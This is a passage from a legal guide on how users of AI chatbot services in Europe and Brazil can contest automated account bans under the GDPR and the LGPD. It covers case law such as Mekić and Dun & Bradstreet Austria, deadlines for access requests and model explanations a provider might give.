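Both articles concern decisions about an individual, so they are of little use against a blanket withdrawal like the one that followed the US order of June 2026, whether software or an engineer switched the models off.

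To tell such a withdrawal from an individual decision, a user can ask whether someone with different personal data would have kept access. In June, nobody would have. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country does depend on personal data. The rule is general, but to apply it the company has to conclude from an IP address, a passport or something similar that this particular user is in such a country. That conclusion can be wrong, and the Russian citizen living in New Zealand would presumably argue that it was in their case.

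If a provider puts a hold on a whole organisation because of one employee's activity, it may have taken a decision about that employee. Colleagues who lost access only because they belonged to the same organisation have a weaker case.

### The test applied to Ana and Jonas

The table covers only the word "solely". A European user also has to show that the effect was serious enough.

| What the company did | Solely automated? | What to ask |
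|---|---|---|
| Software closed the account, and nobody looked at it until the user appealed | Yes | When did the account close, and when did a person first look at it? |
| Staff routinely approved the software's flags | Yes, if they had no real influence | What did the reviewer see, and how often do reviewers clear an account? |
| An employee who could have kept the account open examined the relevant data first | No | What data did the employee use, and are they correct? |
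| The company almost always followed an outside vendor's age or identity result | Probably, by analogy with SCHUFA | What was the result, and how often does the company override one? |
| Software found an exact match with a list that people had compiled | Disputed | What matched, and did anyone check that it concerned this user? |
| The company withdrew the service from everyone | No decision about an individual | Nothing under these two articles |

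The notice that Ana and Jonas received on 2 March 2026 cites "automated signals" and does not mention a review. The first row is the natural starting point for both, although the notice does not rule out the second or third. Jonas should write that he regards the closure as solely automated and ask the provider, if it disagrees, to say who reviewed his account, when, and with what information. If the provider replies only that its team confirmed the signals, he can point out that Uber's much more detailed account of its reviews failed on appeal.

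Ana can ask the same questions. The SCHUFA judgment and the EU guidelines do not bind Brazilian courts or the ANPD, but she can cite them as a sensible reading of the same word. If the answers go against her, she can still ask for a review of her risk score under Almada and Maranhão's broader reading of Article 20. In Europe, the SCHUFA judgment leads to a similar result only if the final decision relied strongly on the score.

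Suppose the provider tells them both that an employee examined their accounts on 5 March and agreed with the software. That reply would help them, because it would mean the software had closed both accounts three days before anyone looked.

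## Checking whether the effect is serious enough and whether an exception applies

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a solely automated ban only if it changes the user's legal position or affects them about as seriously. Jonas therefore has to show how losing his account affected him. If he succeeds, the provider can still argue that one of three exceptions allowed it to leave the decision to software. Ana, by contrast, has to show only that the closure affected her interests.

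### Legal effects and similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's rights or legal status. The EU guidelines on automated decisions give the example of cancelling a contract, which fairly describes the permanent closure of a customer's account. On 17 March 2026, Munich's Higher Regional Court treated the permanent deactivation of an account as a termination that the platform had to justify (Gesetze-Bayern, 2026). The ruling concerned contract law, but it supports a user's argument that a ban is more than a moderation measure.

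Taken literally, the guidelines' example would cover every cancelled subscription, however trivial, and a court may not want to read it that broadly. The argument is also weaker for a temporary suspension, which leaves the contract in place. Jonas should make the argument but not rely on it alone.

The alternative to a legal effect is a similarly significant effect. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the Amsterdam District Court, summarised the guidelines as requiring effects great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent effect on them or, in the extreme case, to exclude or discriminate against them. A permanent ban is lasting and excludes the user by definition, but the user also has to explain what the account was for, to show that losing it is important.

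According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), a study of European rulings, the effect is too small if an algorithm merely passes a person over in a single transaction, but it can be significant if the algorithm flags, downranks or penalises someone in a way that changes their standing and future access. A ban that also stops the user from opening a new account falls into the second category. An applicant who is turned away once at sign-up but may try again next week has a weaker case.

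Mike also argues that a series of minor automated steps can together have a significant effect. A user who faced stricter filters, then received a warning and then lost their account should describe the whole sequence, because the earlier steps may have made the last one inevitable.

### The Mekić ruling

The closest EU authority on measures against an account is a Dutch case about X, formerly Twitter. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a user in Amsterdam, posted a link to a news article about European plans to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and X stopped showing his account and posts in search results, often called a shadowban.

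X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction, and he found out when other users said they could not find him. A further review found the restriction unjustified, and X lifted it five days after imposing it, again without telling him. Mekić had meanwhile asked for his data and for an explanation of any automated decision. X referred him to parts of its privacy policy, and he went to court.

The court ruled on 4 July 2024. X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the software's parameters. The court rejected this, since no person had taken part in the decision to restrict the account.

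The court first noted that the restriction made Mekić harder to find and reduced his reach, which affected his work because he used the account to promote himself professionally. It also considered that if X had reported him to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, he might have faced a criminal complaint in the United States and been refused entry there. The court concluded that the decision could significantly affect him.

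This reasoning helps a banned AI user in several ways. The restriction lasted only five days. The court did not require proof of lost income, and it did not consider whether Mekić could have reached his audience on another network. It also counted the risk of a report to NCMEC, even though X denied making one and the court found too little evidence that X had done so.

However, the court used the threshold only to decide what information X owed Mekić, and it said that the restriction itself was not what X had done wrong. It therefore did not decide whether X had breached the prohibition in Article 22 or could rely on an exception. It gave X a month to provide the information, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay, and a later ruling upheld that penalty, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*.

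The appeal court ruled on X's appeal on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes the appeal as a dispute about trade secrets, which X largely lost, and mentions no challenge to the finding on significance. A user relying on that finding should therefore cite the district court's ruling. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the appeal ruling turned on the facts of the case and did not reinterpret the right of access.

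The reasoning in Mekić's case applies only partly to an AI service. Mekić lost some of his audience, whereas a banned Claude or ChatGPT user usually loses a private tool. But Mekić could still log in and post, while a banned user can't use the account at all. The argument about work applies well to anyone who earns money with the service. The argument about a report to NCMEC applies only to some bans. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material to that organisation, so a user whose holiday photo wrongly matched a known image faces much the same risk as Mekić did, but a user banned for connecting from an unsupported country does not.

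### Rulings in Belgium, Germany and Spain

A month earlier, a Belgian court had reached a similar result and gone further. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) reports that the Ghent Court of Appeal ruled on 3 June 2024 on several measures Facebook had taken against a politician. Meta could show human involvement in only one of them. The court held that the shadowban affected him seriously enough for Article 22, because a politician needs to reach people with his messages, but that deleting his posts and putting warnings on his page did not. He also recovered the cost of advertisements he had bought to reach his own followers.

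Both courts looked at what the claimant used the account for, so the same ban can be significant for one customer and trivial for another. This is difficult for a provider that applies a single automated process to everyone. The Ghent court also stressed that its judgment does not automatically apply to other sanctions Facebook imposes on users.

A German ruling supports the opposite view. Loschelder's *OLG Frankfurt* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, describes a case in which Facebook had deleted a user's hateful comment and temporarily restricted the account. On 30 June 2022, Frankfurt's Higher Regional Court held that the temporary partial block did not count as processing the user's data, and that suppressing a single post was a trivial inconvenience.

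A provider could cite that ruling against a user who lost access for a few days. But it is weak authority on Article 22, which covers decisions based on automated processing, so the block itself does not have to be processing. The claim was for damages, Loschelder's summary does not mention Article 22, and the court ruled more than a year before the SCHUFA judgment. The EU's Court of Justice has since rejected a minimum level of seriousness for damages claims.

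Spain's data-protection authority also rejected a complaint about blocked accounts in a 2022 decision on the dating app Grindr. It did so because employees had analysed the automated signals before blocking anyone, so the decision gives no guidance on how serious a block has to be. Mike doubts that this reasoning would be enough today without evidence that the employees could really have reached a different conclusion.

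### A casual free user

Suppose a student uses a free chatbot for recipes and travel plans, and software closes the account. Under the GDPR the student can argue that even a free account rests on a contract, which the provider has cancelled, and that the exclusion is permanent. The provider will answer that the student can open a free account with a competitor in a few minutes. That answer is likely to succeed. The Ghent court did not think that deleting a politician's posts was serious enough, and losing access to this chatbot seems less serious.

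The result could be different if the student relied on the chatbot because of a disability, or if the stated reason for refusing access was child abuse material, since an accusation of that kind is no less dangerous when access is free.

In Brazil the same student probably qualifies under Article 20 of the LGPD. They have an interest in keeping their conversations and in not being recorded as someone who broke the rules. The provider's best reply is that "interests" means only those the law recognises, and that nobody has a legally protected interest in a particular free service. A Brazilian court could accept that, but the text of Article 20 sets no minimum level of harm.

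A European user still has the general rights under the GDPR when the effect falls below the threshold. Mike gives the example of Caixabank, a Spanish bank. In 2021 the Spanish authority decided that Article 22 did not apply to the bank's customer profiles because employees made the individual decisions, but it still fined the bank €6 million, partly for failing to tell customers properly about those profiles.

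### A paying freelancer whose work stops

Jonas has a much better case. He earns his living with the service, and the provider cancelled his paid contract and cut off all his access. If five days of reduced visibility on X could significantly affect Mekić's work, completely losing a tool he works with should be able to significantly affect a programmer.

The provider will say that rival services are available, which affects how large the user's loss is but doesn't show that there was none. A programmer who used a chatbot for occasional questions may be working normally with another one the same day, having lost only some convenience. A programmer who built a client's product on one model's API, with prompts and tests written for that model, may need weeks to move it and may lose the client. Users also can't be sure that a competitor will accept them, particularly if it uses the same outside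 company for identity checks.

In practice, evidence will distinguish those two programmers' cases. Jonas should keep invoices, messages from clients about missed deadlines, and a record of the hours he spent moving his work. He should also describe his situation on 2 March, when the software closed his account. The test in the guidelines is a decision's potential effect, so finding a replacement quickly should not defeat his claim, though it would weaken it.

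A harder objection is that the provider could not have known how much Jonas depended on the account. Neither the guidelines nor the Amsterdam ruling requires the company to have known this, and a provider that charges for a professional plan should expect its customers to use it for work.

Ana meets the Brazilian test easily. Competing services make no difference to that, although they may matter later if she claims compensation.

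### An adult locked out as a minor

If software estimates that an adult is 16 and closes their account, the provider has excluded them because it got their age wrong. The guidelines treat exclusion as the extreme case of a significant effect. Article 22 can also cover simple age rules. Mike cites a 2019 decision in which Finland's data-protection ombudsman applied it to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically rejected loan applicants using an age threshold.

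Losing a loan usually matters more than losing access to a chatbot. The provider will point out that the user can fix the mistake by showing an identity document, perhaps within ten minutes. If that works, the effect was brief, and most courts would probably find it too slight, at least for a casual user. The user can reply that getting back in required a passport scan or a selfie, which they would not otherwise have handed over. The claim becomes much stronger if the check fails or the provider does not respond.

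The seriousness of the effect also depends on the measure. An adult who is only subject to OpenAI's limits for teenagers' accounts will struggle to meet the European threshold. Someone whose Claude account Anthropic deactivates has a stronger case, because they can't use the account while they challenge the decision.

In Brazil, both measures affect the user's interests, and the age estimate looks like part of the "personal profile" in Article 20. Under either law, the user can also ask the provider to correct the estimate. The right to correction works better here than against most bans because a person's age is a fact.

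### An employee whose organisation is put on hold

An employee whose company's AI accounts are suspended may be unable to do their job that day. The provider can answer that it suspended the company, which has no data-protection rights, that the employee still draws a salary, and that the employer can buy another service. These are good answers against an ordinary member of staff. A contractor paid by the task is closer to Jonas, but still has to show that the provider decided something about them personally.

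The employee whose activity triggered the hold is in a different position. If the provider tells the employer that its software flagged this person's conversations, they may face a disciplinary meeting or lose their job. The Amsterdam court considered an effect on someone's employment significant, and that effect would remain even if the provider restored every account the next morning. This employee should ask what the provider told the employer.

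The wider Brazilian test also helps that employee, since their reputation at work is clearly at stake, but it still requires a decision about the individual.

### The three exceptions to the European prohibition

If the effect is serious enough, the provider has to justify leaving the decision to software. Article 22(2) allows this if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the user, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the user has given explicit consent.

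The provider will probably rely first on the contract exception. It can argue that it cannot offer a safe service without enforcing its rules, and cannot enforce them on millions of accounts by hand. The EU guidelines lend this some support with the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to make a first selection. Anthropic could make a similar point about the volume of its bans.

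Under the guidelines, even useful or cheap automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would be effective. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, the Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to what the user was promised. Jonas can accept that software must deal with thousands of fake accounts opened overnight and still argue that it did not have to close a paying customer's account. The provider could have locked his account and had an employee look at it before closing it, which would have stopped any harm just as quickly.

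The Ghent court considered whether the contract exception covered Meta's shadowban of a politician, since Meta wanted to enforce its rules to protect all users. Meta could not rely on the exception because no human had been involved in imposing the shadowban and the politician had no way to contest it. A provider with a plausible reason for automating can therefore still lose if it offers no proper way to challenge the decision.

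The terms of service may not settle the matter either. In a separate ruling on 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam court held that a clause letting X suspend paid services for any reason and without notice was unfair, and so did not bind Mekić as a consumer, according to *Shadowbanned on X*, a commentary on the case. Mekić paid for X's Premium subscription, according to the media-law news service IRIS Merlin. A provider can hardly call a ban necessary to perform a contract if its only basis is a clause that doesn't bind the customer. But Jonas may not be able to use the consumer rules, because he bought his subscription for his work.

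The exception for decisions authorised by law applies only if the law comes from the EU or a member state, so an American export-control order does not count. The law must also authorise the automated decision and contain safeguards for the person affected. A general duty to protect children or prevent fraud does not obviously authorise automated account closures.

Explicit consent is an unlikely basis for most bans. A user who accepts the terms at sign-up has not expressly agreed that software may later ban them. Consent must also be freely given, and the user can withdraw it at any time, after which a provider that relied on it could no longer ban that user automatically.

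The right to human review still applies under the contract and consent exceptions. If the provider relies on a law, that law must contain the safeguards.

A company that says it makes no decisions covered by Article 22, as Anthropic does, can still argue that an exception would apply to any it did make. It would then have to explain why it told users in its privacy policy that it made no such decisions.

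### Biometric and other sensitive data

The GDPR is stricter about special categories of data, such as data about health, political opinions, religion or sex life, and biometric data used to identify a person. Under Article 22(4), a company may base a significant automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so the needs of a contract are not enough. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

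Identity-check software that compares a selfie with a passport photograph uses biometric data to identify someone. If the software then closes the account because the faces do not match, the provider will usually need the user's explicit consent. Ticking a box may not be enough if the only alternative was to lose the account. Consent would be easier to defend if the user could have chosen a check by an employee instead.

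It is less clear whether estimating age from a selfie uses special category data, because the software may never identify the person. The provider can then argue that the picture is ordinary personal data. Nationality is not a special category, so a user banned because of a Russian passport would have to show that the face comparison, or some other sensitive data, played a part in the decision.

Conversations can raise the same issue, because people tell chatbots about their depression, their faith and whom they vote for. If a classifier flagged one of these conversations and software closed the account, the user can ask whether the ban relied on sensitive data. The provider will say that it was looking for rule violations, not health information. That may be true if a conversation about malware mentioned an illness in passing, but it is much less convincing if the flagged subject was self-harm.

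### No exceptions under the LGPD

The LGPD doesn't prohibit automated decisions, so Ana cannot argue that the provider broke Article 20 merely by letting software close her account. She therefore doesn't need to argue about exceptions, but she also lacks one of Jonas's strongest arguments.

The provider still needs a legal basis for using Ana's data, and Article 11 of the LGPD sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, including biometrics. But Brazilian law is still more accommodating than the GDPR to companies that check identities, because it allows them to use sensitive data without consent to prevent fraud and protect a person's security when they register or log in to an electronic system, unless the person's fundamental rights prevail. If Ana's account had closed after a failed selfie check, the lack of explicit consent would not necessarily have made the check unlawful.

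### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make the contract exception much easier to use. It would redraft Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make significant decisions by software alone. The list would keep the three current exceptions, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Jonas could no longer rely on the argument that an employee could have checked his account. He could still dispute that closing the account was necessary, and he would keep his right to human intervention.

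The Commission says the change is a clarification that would give companies more legal certainty. Providers that close many accounts would have much to gain. EDRi opposes the change. In March 2026, a committee of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, decided to seek advice on how the whole package would affect fundamental rights.

In early December 2026 the proposal was not yet law, and the final wording of Article 22 was undecided. An adviser preparing a complaint in 2027 should check whether the article has changed and when any change took effect, because a later amendment would not normally make a ban from March 2026 lawful.

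## Asking for the reasons

Ana and Jonas cannot tell whether the provider made a mistake until they know what its software reacted to. Both laws let them ask. A request is free, needs no lawyer or special form, and does not stop them from appealing at the same time. They also don't have to know beforehand that software made the decision. Data Privacy Brasil (2026) objected that a guide for Brazilian users of AI expects people to recognise an automated decision, when often they can't. Ana can ask whether hers was automated.

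### Where to send the request

Jonas should write to the provider's Irish subsidiary, which is probably the controller of his data. The GDPR requires a company to tell people who the controller is and how to reach its data protection officer, if it has one. Companies usually do this in their privacy policies. Some providers, including OpenAI, have a separate policy for Europe, so he should check that he is reading that one. Ana should write to the American company. The LGPD requires controllers to publish contact details for their *encarregado*, the person who handles data-protection requests.

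People asking for the reasons should not send their request only through the appeals form. The staff who handle appeals decide whether to reopen accounts, and may respond to a question about data by just upholding the ban.

Both should write from the email address registered to the account and give the date of the closure. A provider with reasonable doubts about the sender's identity may ask for more information, but a demand for a passport scan will be hard to justify if the person can reply from the registered address.

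Neither should delete the account first, even if the provider still allows it, because the records they need may be deleted with it. Jonas can ask the provider to keep them under Article 18 of the GDPR, which covers data that a company no longer needs but a person needs for a legal claim. Downloading an automatic data export is sensible, but it may contain only what the user typed and leave out the flags and scores that led to the ban.

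### What to ask for

Three provisions of the GDPR cover the reasons for an automated decision. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require the company to give information about such decisions without being asked. Article 13 applies to data that came from the person, and Article 14 to data from elsewhere, including a score that the company calculated itself. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request the same information, namely "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union read the three provisions together in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading judgment on the subject. Jonas should base his request on Article 15 and cite the other two to show that the company should have told him already.

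In Brazil, Article 18 of the LGPD lists the general rights, including access, and Article 19 sets out how and when a company must answer an access request. The first paragraph of Article 20 entitles a person to clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures used to make an automated decision.

| What to ask for | GDPR | LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of all personal data connected with the closure, including flags, risk scores, summaries of conversations, log-in locations and the results of age or identity checks | Art. 15(1) and (3) | Arts. 18(II) and 19 |
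| The source of any data the user did not supply | Art. 15(1)(g) | Art. 19(II) |
| Who else received the data | Art. 15(1)(c) | Art. 18(VII) |
| Whether software closed the account by itself, and when a person first looked at it | Art. 15(1)(h) | Art. 20, para. 1 |
| Which rule the user supposedly broke, which data led to that conclusion, and how | Art. 15(1)(h) | Art. 20, para. 1, and Art. 19(II) |
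| What the closure means for the future, such as whether the provider will refuse a new account | Art. 15(1)(h) | Art. 20, para. 1, arguably |
| What difference in the data would have kept the account open | Art. 15(1)(h), as the Court of Justice reads it | Art. 20, para. 1, arguably |

Numbering the items helps because a provider that considers one of them secret then has no excuse for ignoring the others. If the provider replies that an employee made the decision, it may dispute the last four rows, but it still has to answer the first three.

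The EU guidelines on automated decisions suggest further questions about profiles. According to the summary of them in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), it is good practice for a company to tell people which categories of data went into a profile, why those categories matter, how it built the profile, including any statistics it used, and how it used the profile to reach the decision. For example, a user whom software judged to be a minor could ask why their login times are supposed to indicate their age.

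### When the answer is due

Suppose that Jonas and Ana both email their requests on Wednesday 4 March 2026, two days after losing their accounts.

Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives the provider one month from receiving Jonas's request to respond. The month ends on 4 April, the Saturday before Easter, but EU rules move a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday to the next working day, which is Tuesday 7 April. The provider may take two further months, until 4 June, if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell Jonas about the delay and the reasons within the first month. A request about one closed account is not obviously complex, although removing other people's data from long conversations could take time. If Jonas sends a new question on 20 April, the provider has until 20 May to answer it. If it doesn't answer, he can complain to a supervisory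 authority or go to court.

Ana's deadline is shorter but less certain. Article 19 of the LGPD lets her choose between a simplified answer, which the provider must supply immediately, and a clear and complete statement within 15 days of the request, by 19 March. The article covers confirmation that a company holds a person's data, and access to those data. Article 20 sets no deadline for explaining an automated decision. The Brazilian scholars Bioni, Silva and Martins wrote in 2022 that the LGPD specifies no deadline for most of a person's rights, with confirmation and access as exceptions. On that view, the provider could send Ana her data on 19 March and give its reasons later.

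Her best answer is Article 19 itself, which requires the complete statement to indicate the origin of the data, the purpose of the processing and "the criteria used". Any criteria the provider used to decide to close her account arguably belong in that statement. She should therefore cite both articles and ask the provider to supply everything within 15 days. The provider can reply that Article 19 means the criteria for processing data in general, and no binding rule yet settles which reading is correct.

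The ANPD has drafted rules on explaining and reviewing automated decisions. Advocacia-Geral da União's *Parecer nº 00056/2025/GAB/PFE/ANPD/PGF/AGU* (2025), an opinion by the government lawyers attached to the regulator, says the draft would give companies 15 days to explain an automated decision and 30 days to answer a request for review. The explanation would have to cover how the system works, the data and criteria it used, the risks and the stages of the decision. Before the review, the person would have five days to comment on whether the data needed correcting. Foreign companies would have to name a representative in Brazil, which would make it easier to know where to write. The draft is not entirely in Ana's favour, because it would limit review to decisions that significantly affect a person's interests or rights, a threshold the LGPD does not contain.

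Ana can cite the draft as a sign of what the regulator considers reasonable, but it doesn't bind the provider. The project dates from the ANPD's 2021–2022 agenda. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reported that it was still pending in October 2026, when the regulator had finished or closed only two of the 19 projects on its current agenda. The draft *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028*, which the ANPD (2026) opened for comment on 1 September, schedules the project's final approval for the first half of 2027. It also plans a separate project on Article 20, which would cover how much companies must disclose about their criteria but would reach only public consultation by the end of 2028.

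### The debate over a right to explanation

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled someone like Jonas to an explanation of his own case. Article 22, which lists the safeguards a company must offer, does not mention an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but does not create rights by itself.

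Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR entitled people only to general information about how an automated system works. Selbst and Powles disagreed the same year. They thought that information could be "meaningful" only if it helped a person use their rights, and that Articles 13 to 15 therefore contained a right to explanation. State and colleagues, who cite both papers, start from the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to a person who doesn't know why the company made it. France and Hungary avoided the problem by writing a right to explanation into their national laws.

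The dispute matters in practice because general information is easy to give. The provider could tell every banned customer that its software considers conversations, log-in locations and payment details, but Jonas still wouldn't know which of these led to his ban.

Brazil has its own debate about the right to explanation. One of the prize-winning essays in ANPD's *II Prêmio Danilo Doneda 2024* (2026) examines that right under the LGPD.

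### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the European dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had reached the score.

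CK had won, but she still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court. The court noticed that the information the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the assessment it had given the phone company had led to her rejection. A court-appointed expert thought that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check all this, she would also need a list of scores that the agency had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers.

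The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result in their case. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for that person to understand which data it used. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the system is complicated. The court's main reason, which State and colleagues also give, was that a person needs to understand a decision to contest it.

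The court did not adopt the expert's list. The law requires concise, intelligible information. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy it, because most people could not understand either. A banned user therefore does better to ask for a plain account of what the software concluded and from which data than to demand a classifier's source code or weights.

That should be easier for some AI providers than it was for a credit agency. Anthropic, for example, prompts some of its classifiers, so it has already written down in ordinary language what they should detect. Such a provider could summarise the relevant instruction and identify the conversation that triggered it. The instruction would give the user something specific to respond to, though it would not show why the model classified the conversation as a match.

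The judgment interprets the right to information about decisions covered by Article 22, so an AI provider can still argue that a person took the decision or that its effect was too small. CK's case does not settle the second point, even though it concerned only €10 a month, because the court did not examine whether the refusal had affected her seriously enough. The right to an explanation is separate from the right to check that data are accurate. If Jonas suspects that the log-in records are wrong, he needs the copy of his data as well as the reasons.

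### Trade secrets before a European authority or court

A provider's detection software may contain trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact combination of signals that reveals a fraudulent account could qualify. The rule that Jonas supposedly broke is published, so it can't be a trade secret, and it is hard to see how the fact that he logged in from a particular place could be one.

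In CK's case the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or court dealing with the case, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all, part or none of it. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal someone else's personal data, as it might if a provider suspended an organisation because of one employee's conversations.

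Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The court ruled this out because EU law requires weighing the interests in each case, and a member state cannot decide the result in advance. A clause in a provider's terms that it never discloses its reasons would presumably not justify a refusal either.

The judgment leaves open whether the company must contact the authority as soon as it withholds something or only after the person complains. Jonas should ask the provider to identify what it is withholding, give its reasons, and confirm that it will supply the material to the authority. A specific reply would narrow any later dispute. X largely lost its trade secrets argument in the Mekić appeal in April 2026, so providers have reason to be careful about relying on secrecy alone.

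### Secrecy and the ANPD's audit power

In Brazil, by contrast, if the company claims secrecy, the ANPD may audit the automated processing for discrimination, but is not required to. The law does not provide for the ANPD to weigh Ana's interest in knowing the reasons against the company's interest in secrecy.

An audit could therefore find no discrimination and still leave Ana without an explanation. If software closed her account because it misclassified a large coding job as an attack, the error would have nothing to do with discrimination. The audit power would be more useful to someone who suspected that the provider had treated a passport from a particular country as a reason for a ban, especially since the ANPD could compare many accounts, while a user sees only their own.

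The draft rule would bring Brazil somewhat closer to the European position. A company would have to justify any refusal in writing and could not rely on secrecy in general terms. However, the Advocacia-Geral da União pointed out that the draft refers to a "proven" commercial or industrial secret without setting out how a company would prove it. Until the rule is final, Ana can ask the provider which part of the information is secret and request the rest, which probably includes the category of rule she supposedly broke.

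### Three answers to Jonas

Suppose that on 28 February Jonas tested a client's product from Hamburg through the client's private network, which routed his connection through a server in a country the provider does not support. He does not know that this is why he lost his account. The provider might answer his request in any of the following ways.

An evasive answer:

> We closed your account because our systems detected activity that violates our policies. We cannot share further details because we must protect our trade secrets and the security of our services. Our privacy policy explains how we use personal data.

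This reply could have been sent to any banned customer. It leaves out which rule was applied, what data was used and whether a person was involved, and it doesn't include a copy of Jonas's data. The company also uses secrecy as a reason to withhold everything, which recital 63 of the GDPR rules out. X similarly referred Mekić to its privacy policy, and the Amsterdam court ordered it to provide more information.

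A partial answer:

> Our software closed your account automatically on 2 March. It combines log-in locations, payment details, the number of requests and the content of conversations into a risk score. Your score was 93 out of 100. We attach a copy of your account data and conversations.

Jonas now has a valuable admission that software acted alone. But the list of factors applies to every customer, and the score shows only that the software rated him a high risk. CK was in much the same position when she learned that her data had been weighted equally. Jonas still doesn't know which rule he supposedly broke or which of his data raised the score, so he can do little more than deny everything. The answer also omits the consequences, such as whether he can open another account.

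An adequate answer:

> Our software closed your account on 2 March because it classified you as using our service from an unsupported country. No employee reviewed the closure beforehand. The software relied mainly on four log-ins on 28 February from an internet address that our location supplier places in that country. The high number of requests you sent that night also counted, but less. If those log-ins had come from an address in Germany, your account would have stayed open. While this decision stands, we will refuse any new account in your name. We attach the log-in records and your risk score. We have withheld the score at which our software closes accounts, because it would help people evade our checks, but we will give it to the data-protection authority. You can send us your comments and ask an employee to reconsider the decision.

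The provider's answer is short and contains no formula, but Jonas can spot the mistake at once and prove where he was with a message from the client. The answer doesn't name the provider's location supplier, which Jonas can ask for as the source of the data. He also has to take the provider's word that the log-ins mattered more than the number of requests, because he cannot run the software himself.

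### The limits of counterfactual statements

The sentence about logging in from Germany is a counterfactual statement: access would have continued if one fact had been different. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. It did not require such statements or hold that one would always be enough.

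Counterfactual explanations point a person to the fact worth disputing without revealing how the whole system works. But they can be true and still mislead. If an account was closed only because a Russian passport and a foreign log-in together pushed its score over the limit, the provider could truthfully say that a different log-in would have prevented the closure, without mentioning the passport. With a classifier that scans conversations, changing a few words in a prompt might have avoided the flag, but that would not tell the user what the provider thought they were doing wrong. A counterfactual also does not show that the data were correct or the rule was lawful.

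Explanations can also be unreliable. Developers often explain a complex model with separate software that compares the model's inputs and outputs after the decision. State and colleagues showed legal experts several such explanations of an invented bank's credit decisions. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study had only nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, and it concerned credit, so its results are suggestive at most.

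The study also discusses the conflicting interests of the company and the person affected. In a dispute over a ban, the provider chooses the method of explanation and usually wants the ban to stand. Methods differ in how they calculate each piece of data's contribution to a result, so the provider may be able to choose, without lying, whichever of several defensible explanations is hardest to contest. In CK's case, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account did not match what had happened.

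Jonas should therefore ask how the provider produced its explanation, and request the records the software made at the time. A log entry from 2 March that records the supported-country rule is better evidence than an account written in April. If the two differ, the provider has to explain the difference, as the credit agency had to in CK's case.

### The objection that explanations help abusers

Providers have a serious argument against giving detailed reasons. A fraudster with 500 accounts could request an explanation for each, compare the answers and work out which signals to avoid. Counterfactual statements would be particularly helpful to the fraudster, since they come close to instructions for not being caught. The harm would fall on other people, such as the targets of a scam, and under the GDPR access should not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others.

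The argument is strongest for exact thresholds and for signals that abusers don't know about, such as a technical trace that links several accounts to one operator. It is much weaker for the rule and the basic facts. Telling Jonas that he appeared to be in an unsupported country reveals little to fraudsters, who can read the list of supported countries and already know that internet addresses indicate location. They can also experiment by creating accounts and noting which ones get closed. An honest customer with one account can't do that, so withholding the reasons hurts that customer more than it hurts fraudsters.

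The GDPR also gives providers some protection against mass requests. Only living people have access rights, which makes requests difficult for someone operating under 500 invented names. A company may also refuse requests if it can show that they are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might then argue that Jonas only wants his account back. He could answer that he is checking whether the company used his data lawfully, which is the purpose of the right.

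Some cases justify more secrecy than others. A provider investigating a network that distributes child abuse material has good reason to withhold almost everything about how it found the accounts. But the user may be innocent and the accusation is grave, so an authority also has good reason to examine the evidence. Under the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the authority sees the sensitive material, and the user may receive only part of it.

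### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

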